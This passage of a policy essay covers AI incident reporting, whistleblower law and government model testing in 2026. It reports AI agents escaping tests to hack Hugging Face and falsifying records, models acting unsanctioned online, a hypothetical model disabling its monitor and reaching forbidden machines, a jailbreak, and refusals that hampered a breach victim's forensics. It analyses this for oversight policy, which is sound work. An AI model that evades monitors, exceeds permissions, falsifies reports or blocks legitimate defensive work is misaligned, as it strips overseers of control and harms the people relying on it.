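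The Institute for Law & AI proposed more detailed amendments to SB 53. Its main change is to make certain events reportable when they happen, whether or not anyone comes to harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or removal;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

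The Hugging Face breach would meet at least two of the criteria on this list. The list's advantage is that a company can decide whether to report based on what happened, such as whether a model attacked someone, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid the duty to report by not looking for them.

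Other amendments would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their size, and let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation. The office could compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts, and confidentially warn other developers about a shared weakness. Those warnings are useful because one event can be both a safety incident and a security incident. The breach was a safety failure for OpenAI from which competitors could learn, but it was also a security failure for Hugging Face, and publishing the details might help other attackers.

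LawAI would also require developers to report near misses, and any other event that they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Because the test is the developer's own opinion, the duty avoids legal uncertainty but would be hard to enforce against a company that claimed to have seen nothing important. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and that experts agree they should not punish people for reporting. LawAI's proposal for Europe is closer to aviation practice. It suggests that the Commission could reward companies that report all their incidents by trusting them more, or even by shielding them from sanctions.

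California's attorney general gave developers a reason to want such protection when he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the week of the November recommendations, as CalMatters reported. A company that expects a lawsuit may write as little as the law allows. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

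US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA, it would cover companies that hold or seek Defense Department contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to tell the Defense Department about any confirmed or suspected significant breach of their models' security, including espionage, theft and sabotage. They would also have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. In October the bill was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

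S. 5601 mostly concerns attacks on AI companies. The Hugging Face breach originated at an AI company, so the bill would cover it only if the Pentagon treated it as an acute national security risk. An attack on an allied government's health portal might be more likely to qualify. The bill also relies on the government's purchasing power, so it would not cover a developer that neither sells to the Pentagon nor wants to. Within those limits, both camps have reason to support it, because those who see AI as a product can regard the theft of weights as a crime against a business, and those who see it as an autonomous agent can regard it as a possible route to losing control.

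Members of the House of Representatives have proposed other versions. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, and override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress passed it in that form, a wider Californian definition might never take effect. A draft defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department and protect those who disclose them (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026)).

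The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November, would create the closest equivalent to aviation's accident investigators, a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). It could investigate a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a chatbot that told patients the wrong dose.

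### What each kind of registry would miss

The table applies three definitions to six events. The Hugging Face breach, the fraud and the deleted code come from real cases, and the others are hypothetical. The answers are the most likely readings of the definitions, but a court might disagree. In the European column, the model or system is assumed to be on the EU market.

| Event | SB 53 now | SB 53 as LawAI would amend it | EU definition with the Commission's extension |
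|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test and hack a company | Only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably |
| A foreign state steals unreleased weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Probably |
| A model is caught evading its monitor inside the company and does no damage | Only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not |
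| A chatbot's wrong dose kills one patient | No | Only if the developer thinks it bears materially on public health | Yes |
| Criminals use AI in a $25.6 million fraud | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A coding agent accidentally deletes a company's code | No | Only if it circumvented controls | Probably not |

The European definition covers the patient's death because it was written for products. Both versions of SB 53 focus on catastrophe and loss of control, so they mostly omit the harms that people who see AI as a product expect to be most common. LawAI's version would add deaths and serious injuries below the threshold of 50, but only if they involved weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes, loss of control, or automated AI research. None of the three definitions covers the fraud, although it cost more than many incidents that airlines have to report.

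A registry built for consumer harm could still have recorded the 2026 incidents, because each had a victim. Hugging Face, the operators of RubyGems and the Australian government could all have filed reports if they had had a form and a reason to use it, but they would have described the incidents as cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so an early report could hardly have identified the cause. Officials might have seen a pattern before July if they had linked the May and June incidents to the same developer, but that would have taken technical staff and probably OpenAI's help. Only the developer could have reported that hundreds of agents had cooperated and some had falsified their records, which is what most worries those who see AI as an agent.

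A registry that covered only loss of control would have a different flaw: it would miss failures like those of Epic's sepsis tool, which overlooked cases in hospitals without evading any controls. Each failure may have looked to doctors like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and the pattern became visible only when researchers compared the tool's predictions with the outcomes of many patients.

California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents (Sidley), but that doesn't solve this problem, because their reports fall under the same definition as developers' reports. Widening the definition to include every harmful product failure would create another problem. Wei and Heim warn that overly low thresholds can swamp a system with unhelpful reports, and that product complaints can crowd out safety problems. An office that receives fifty thousand complaints about bad advice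 might take weeks to find a report of an escaped agent.

Two linked systems would suit both camps better. Regulators of medicine, transport or finance could collect reports of ordinary harm in their own fields, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer, while a central office with technical staff received reports of loss of control, theft of model weights and serious near misses. Wei and Heim see a similar division in other industries, where national systems concentrate on severe events and on those that predict greater risks. The danger is that reporting becomes fragmented, as in American cybersecurity, which already has at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, spread over 22 federal agencies. A common form would reduce the burden, as would a rule that the receiving office must pass on reports that belong elsewhere. Without that rule, a hospital's report about an AI agent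 that disabled its own safety checks might go to a medical regulator that didn't recognize its importance.

Even a good central office would depend on what developers told it. In the table's third event, a model evades its monitor inside the company and does no damage, so no outside victim could report it. LawAI's amendments would make the event reportable, but if managers decided that the model had merely malfunctioned, probably only their own employees would know otherwise.

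## Whistleblower protection

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Many dangers from AI involve no violation of the law, so an employee who warns the government about one can lose her job and have no claim against the company.

Each camp can give an example of why AI whistleblowers need protection. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups discuss Adam, a teenager who took his own life after confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, but no law would have protected an employee who reported them outside the company. The groups suggest that a report might have saved him, though nobody can know. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite the Hugging Face breach. They say it is unclear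 whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breach and warned the government. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the statutes for private companies each cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

The demand for a new law grew out of how OpenAI treated departing employees. The company asked them to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

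In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Institute for Law and AI quotes their point that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept open criticism and to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The Institute credits the controversy with helping to persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

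### Protections in force

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of federal, state or local law. The employee may report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to correct the problem.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who report dangers as well as violations, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee who can investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from what the act defines as a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to *California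 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A large developer that ignores its published framework violates SB 53, and any employee can report the violation under the Labor Code. The employee's protection therefore depends partly on how much the company chose to promise in that framework.

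New York's labour law is broader than most because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no law has been broken.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants. They may report directly to the authorities, and the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for this in November 2025. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. The Directive concerns breaches of law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and it protects people who had reasonable grounds for a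 report that turned out to be mistaken.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. It would also protect those who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem.

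A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Federal employees have had the same danger standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

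The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, but that shows little about how many senators oppose the bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November.

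A second route is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it. Negotiators were still working on the final text in November (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). If both routes fail, the whistleblower bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the Senate, and Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that now has the bill (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

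### One engineer under five laws

Suppose an engineer maintains the training computers at a large AI company in San Francisco. In the logs, she finds that an unreleased model instructed to speed up some software switched off a monitoring program and tried to reach machines it had no permission to use. Nobody was hurt. She tells her manager, who decides to keep the model running.

| Law | What she must reasonably believe | Whom she may tell | Does it protect her? |
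|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code | The company broke a law | Government agency, manager, colleague who can correct it | Only if she can point to a violation, such as a breach of the company's SB 53 framework |
| SB 53 | The company broke SB 53, or there is a danger of catastrophe | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, some safety colleagues | No, because safety is not her job |
| New York labour law, if she worked there | The company broke a law, or there is a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | Possibly |
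| EU Directive, if she worked there | The company breached the AI Act | Company channel, authorities, sometimes the press | Uncertain, because the Act may not cover an unreleased model |
| Federal bill, if passed | The company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or broke federal law | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, manager | Probably |

The answer matters most in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Unless the company's framework covers what happened, the engineer is unprotected from her first conversation with her manager, because the general code does not protect a report that describes no violation, even one made inside the company. To find out whether the framework applies, she would have to compare the logs with a legal document unrelated to her work.

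Even the federal bill leaves some cases unclear. It protects reports of a company's failure to respond, so if the manager had shut the model down that afternoon, the whistleblower might have had no protection for telling Congress about it. The word "specific" is also open to interpretation. Courts applying the same phrase to federal employees ask how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Someone who sees AI as a product might think the model endangered nobody outside the building, while someone who sees it as an autonomous agent might call the episode an early attempt to escape. A judge would not have to choose between these views, because the test is whether the whistleblower's belief was reasonable, which is easier to show after the breaches of 2026.

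None of the American laws in the table protects her if she takes the logs to a journalist or an outside research group. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information". Twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a warning. The federal bill would probably not have protected them, because its list of recipients does not include private organisations. The signatories of the 2024 letter had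 asked for a way to report to such organisations.

### What critics want added

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it helps only people who have already spoken up. It would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but companies could still use them, and employees who don't know that a clause is void will obey it. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for imposing such an agreement even if it never silences anyone, and one case in 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would help employees who are still deciding whether to report.

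They also want the bill to mention equity. Staff at private AI companies often hold much of their pay in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. A court might treat the loss of those shares as retaliation, or consider their value too speculative to compensate. One sentence in the bill would settle the matter. Its absence is odd, since the threat to Kokotajlo's equity started the campaign.

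Unpaid testers are a third omission, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. An academic who finds a dangerous flaw can lose access to the model and have no remedy. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill would not protect some contracted evaluators, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The state-law gap matters because Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53. To be protected, an employee who told a federal agency that her company had ignored its framework would also have to show a substantial and specific danger.

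Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, is less critical of the bill in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*. He says that at most it "doesn't go far enough", and he doesn't see it as a giveaway to industry. Legislators could pass the bill now and fix most of these gaps later, as Congress did with financial whistleblower law after Enron and again after 2008.

### Why the two camps agree on it

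Whistleblower protection places little burden on a company unless the company punishes someone for reporting a problem. It doesn't depend on a computing threshold that could go out of date, and it doesn't transfer any decisions about AI from companies to officials. If AI turns out to be an ordinary product with few hidden dangers, there will be few reports and the law will rarely be used.

People who see AI as a product can also regard the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as treating AI like other fields, since its procedures follow those in the finance, tax and car safety laws (National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill also suits them because it applies to employers that use AI as well as those that develop it. For example, it could protect a nurse who warned that her hospital was ignoring cases missed by a sepsis tool. It also covers staff who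 work with unreleased models, the main concern of people who fear loss of control.

The bill has supporters on both sides. Senator Josh Hawley, a co-sponsor, said of AI agents in September 2026 that "they're a product" and declined to say whether AI threatens humanity's existence (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Kokotajlo, whose case helped to inspire the bill, expects AI agents to become superintelligent.

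Agreement weakens when legislators attach whistleblower protection to other measures. Utah's House Bill 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it would also have required safety plans and incident reports. The White House called the whole bill "unfixable," and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act combines whistleblower protection with an override of state laws. A supporter of whistleblower protection could reasonably vote against it, especially if the override put SB 53's protections in doubt.

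### Remaining objections

Companies worry that employees will expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts this as a real trade-off but argues that the federal bill also safeguards employers' legitimate interests. For example, the bill protects reports only to a limited list of recipients and gives no right to publish. Existing federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Seeing AI as an agent raises another worry, that a report might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or steal its weights. The bill lets a worker send this information to any member of Congress and sets no rules for keeping it safe. An encrypted channel like the AI Office's would reduce the risk without narrowing workers' rights.

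Another fear is that employees will file weak claims, or raise a safety concern when they expect to lose their jobs. The bill offers no reward for reporting, which removes one motive for doing so. A worker must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Labor Department can make a worker who complains in bad faith pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees, which is a weak deterrent. But without a formal process, outsiders have only competing accounts of why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

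The hardest objection is that a protected warning may achieve nothing. The Labor Department would rule on whether a company retaliated, not on whether its model was dangerous. If the danger broke no law, the regulator who received the report might have no power to act on it, and the United States has no federal AI regulator that the engineer could obviously turn to. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends requirements for the agencies that receive reports. An official handling the engineer's report would need to be able to read training logs and know whom to call that day if the model was still running.

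## Government capacity to evaluate AI models

Officials who are warned that an AI model is dangerous have to find out whether the warning is true. A few governments now have small bodies that test AI models, and both camps want those bodies to have more expertise. Both also support testing models and passing on the results, but they disagree about whether governments should be allowed to hold back a model's release.

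### What an evaluator needs

To check the engineer's report that an unreleased model had switched off its monitor, an agency would need staff who can read training logs and design experiments, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it examines. It would also need secure computers to run dangerous tests without harming anyone outside. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute needed a network that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack safely when it tested the model on a simulated 32-step network attack.

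The agency also needs access to the model. America's road safety regulator can buy the cars it crash-tests like any other customer. Testers can similarly examine a released AI model, but before release they depend on the developer for access. The quality of the access matters too. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers who check only that the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so they need a record of every step. They may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because if the model refuses every dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusals.

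A company that voluntarily gives an agency access to its models can later withdraw it, so the agency may want legal authority to demand access. Its findings must also reach someone who can act on them, such as the developer, who can fix the model, or a cybersecurity agency that can warn hospitals and power companies.

### The American centre

The Biden administration created the main American body for testing AI models inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

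No statute sets out CAISI's duties. It works through voluntary agreements, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from other agencies could take part, in classified settings where necessary.

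Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. In August members of Congress began asking why. Withholding the assessments matters most to those who see AI as a product, because a hospital or bank can't use unpublished results to choose a model. Someone who fears loss of control might accept secrecy if officials read the results and acted on them.

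CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Even so, many people in Washington think CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in the city, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

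Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften findings to please the industry, others hope the connection will bring the centre more attention and money, and both could happen. An evaluator needs decision-makers to listen to it, but it also needs to be able to give them unwelcome results, and CAISI has no legal protection if it does.

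### The British institute and the European office

The British AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has far more money than CAISI and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a federal loan, and says the institute has almost six times as much. By these comparisons, the institute gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

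The institute also has closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that it kept classified, so the comparison doesn't prove that its tests were worse. But the developers received the British results and could then fix the weaknesses.

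The European Union's AI Office is the only one of the three with legal force behind its requests. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

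| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements, no statute of its own | No regulatory powers | AI Act |
| Access before release | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Model Report from companies that signed the Code of Practice |
| Power to demand access | No | No | Yes |
| Power over a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, through the Commission |
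| Main users of its findings | Other agencies, the White House, developers | Developers, cybersecurity officials, ministers | The Commission |

The AI Act does not require the Office's approval before release, so a company can sell a model once it has met its own duties. The Commission's powers apply after release, and a recall works only if the company still controls the model. Those who see AI as an autonomous agent would consider this a serious gap, since a system that has copied itself elsewhere cannot be recalled.

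### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's strongest AI models off the market without a licensing law. Five Democratic senators described the removal in a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office published as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later accounts described as the discovery of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals. After private negotiations, a group of trusted partners regained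 access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. Transformer found little sign that the test influenced the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. The United States had testers, secure facilities and access to the model, but it had no settled process for using test results in the decision and no published standard that Anthropic or anyone else could use to judge whether the jailbreak justified the order.

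The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real and did not object to intervention itself, but they asked for public criteria, a right for companies to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also warned that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Their example was Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the July breach because American models refused to help with much of the forensic work. Those refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, so they are weak evidence about export controls, but they do support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restrictions meant for attackers can leave victims less able to defend themselves.

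The order would not have reassured someone who fears autonomous AI either. It was about who could use the models, and the senators mention no limit on what Anthropic's American staff could do with them inside the company.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In August 2026 the British institute reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during testing. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July also began during evaluations, which the companies ran themselves.

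Tests of a model's hacking skill become riskier as they become more realistic. A realistic test needs a capable model, few safeguards and an environment that resembles the real world, and each of these makes an escape more likely or more damaging. Under the product framing, an escape is an industrial accident, and the agency running the test should pay for the damage and improve its containment, as a chemical laboratory would. Under the agent framing, the escape could itself be the catastrophe if the model is strong enough and nobody can shut it down.

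Government testing can therefore fail the weak no-regret test if the agency is careless. Preventing this mostly takes money and staff, to provide isolated networks, people who watch each test as it runs, and a way to stop it at once. A budget of $10 million a year would have to cover all of this as well as the research. Testing on the developer's premises avoids sending the model elsewhere, but it lets the company control what the testers see.

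### Where testing becomes licensing

Testing gives the government information about an AI model, but the company can still release the model whatever the testers find. If an official can delay or refuse the release because of the findings, the government is licensing the model, even if the law calls it something else.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same divide as a matter of degree. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they list three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency or executive powers. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June order had all three,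 since the government described no harm that had already occurred, put the burden on Anthropic and its customers, and acted on executive authority in a single day.

They rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and even see a benefit in it, because early access gives defenders time to prepare for a model's new capabilities. They estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. If the gap is three months, a 30-day head start for defenders is a third of the time before attackers can get a comparable model from elsewhere. But they object to government approval of each release, because they expect it to end in official control over what AI researchers may publish.

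President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up the voluntary 30-day review, which an earlier draft had set at 90 days. On paper, the order provides for testing only, and it expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

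*New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the scheme will be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and national security scrutiny. The order came in the same month as the action against Anthropic, which showed other developers what such scrutiny could involve. A voluntary test backed by an undefined threat puts some of the same pressure on companies as a licence requirement, but without safeguards such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

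### The bills

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would require companies to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model for testing, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could then offer security guidance, which the company would not have to follow. A new board at NIST would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered, so the requirement would not depend on a computing threshold. Companies that run critical infrastructure, and their software suppliers, could test the model against their own systems in a secure facility before release. This early access would support the kind of resilience that people who see AI as a product want, and would also help officials recognise a dangerous model.

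The enforcement clause is less clear. A company that broke the 21-day rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance, so the company could be fined until the agency finished, which is close to needing its permission. The company would get seven days' notice to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer that kept to the timetable would not face these fines, and could release its model on the 21st day whatever the NSA thought.

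The weights clause would create a second copy of a company's most valuable secret. Under the agent framing, that copy also gives thieves a second chance to steal a dangerous system. The duty to hand over weights starts only when a company is about to put a model on the market, so it would not cover a model that stays inside the company.

Warner's other bill, with the Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give the government access to models 45 days before release. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as part of a wider push for AI safety regulation. An attempt to pass it failed on 29 September. The longer period would help testers, who could hardly finish a thorough study in three weeks, but it would cost developers more if their models were ready to sell. This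 kind of access is still testing if the company can release its model on the 45th day regardless of the result, but it would become licensing if officials could extend the period until they were satisfied.

A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would go further by setting up a compulsory evaluation programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to submit safety data and could not deploy a system without complying, CircleID's *US senators push for federal oversight of advanced AI systems* reported. How close this comes to a licence depends on whether "complying" means submitting the data or passing the evaluation.

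Other proposals allow releases by default but let the government stop them in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license private organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would not need a licence to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government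 block unsafe models.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power to suspend models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent threat of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The draft would have made the 12 June order against Anthropic much harder to issue, which is an obvious advantage for the company.

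| Proposal | What the government would see | What officials could do | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | The model, up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Advise | Testing |
| Warner's July bill | The model and its weights, 21 days before release | Advise, and fine a company that misses the deadline | Compulsory testing |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Safety data and evaluations | Keep a system off the market until its developer complies | Licensing, if compliance means passing |
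| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Suspend a model in an emergency | Licensing power for emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft | Warnings from private evaluators | Ask a judge to suspend a model | Same, with a court's approval |

Emergency powers put the burden of proof on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, whereas a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, Anthropic's version would be less extraordinary than the June order, because it requires a near and serious danger and leaves the decision to a court. For those who see AI as an agent, the problem is the requirement that the danger be "imminent". A system that conceals its aims would give officials little evidence until it acted, and by then a hearing might come too late. The two camps could agree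 on court-ordered suspension and still disagree about whether it would ever work against such a system, which is the most important case.

Some consumer-focused organisations also want more than testing. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media joined the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent evaluations. Such rules are compatible with seeing AI as a product, since car manufacturers must also meet binding safety standards. The objection to licensing is therefore strongest among those in the product camp who put resilience and open access first.

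Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a mixed system in October. NIST would write the standards, the government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check before a release that the developer met federal safeguards (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute liked the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary, and warned against prescriptive rules. If a failed audit blocked the release, the standards would become conditions of a licence.

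Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes when the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* was published (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law and up to $20 million a year. It would add no new power over model releases, so neither camp would have to make a concession to vote for it.

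### Evaluators inside the companies

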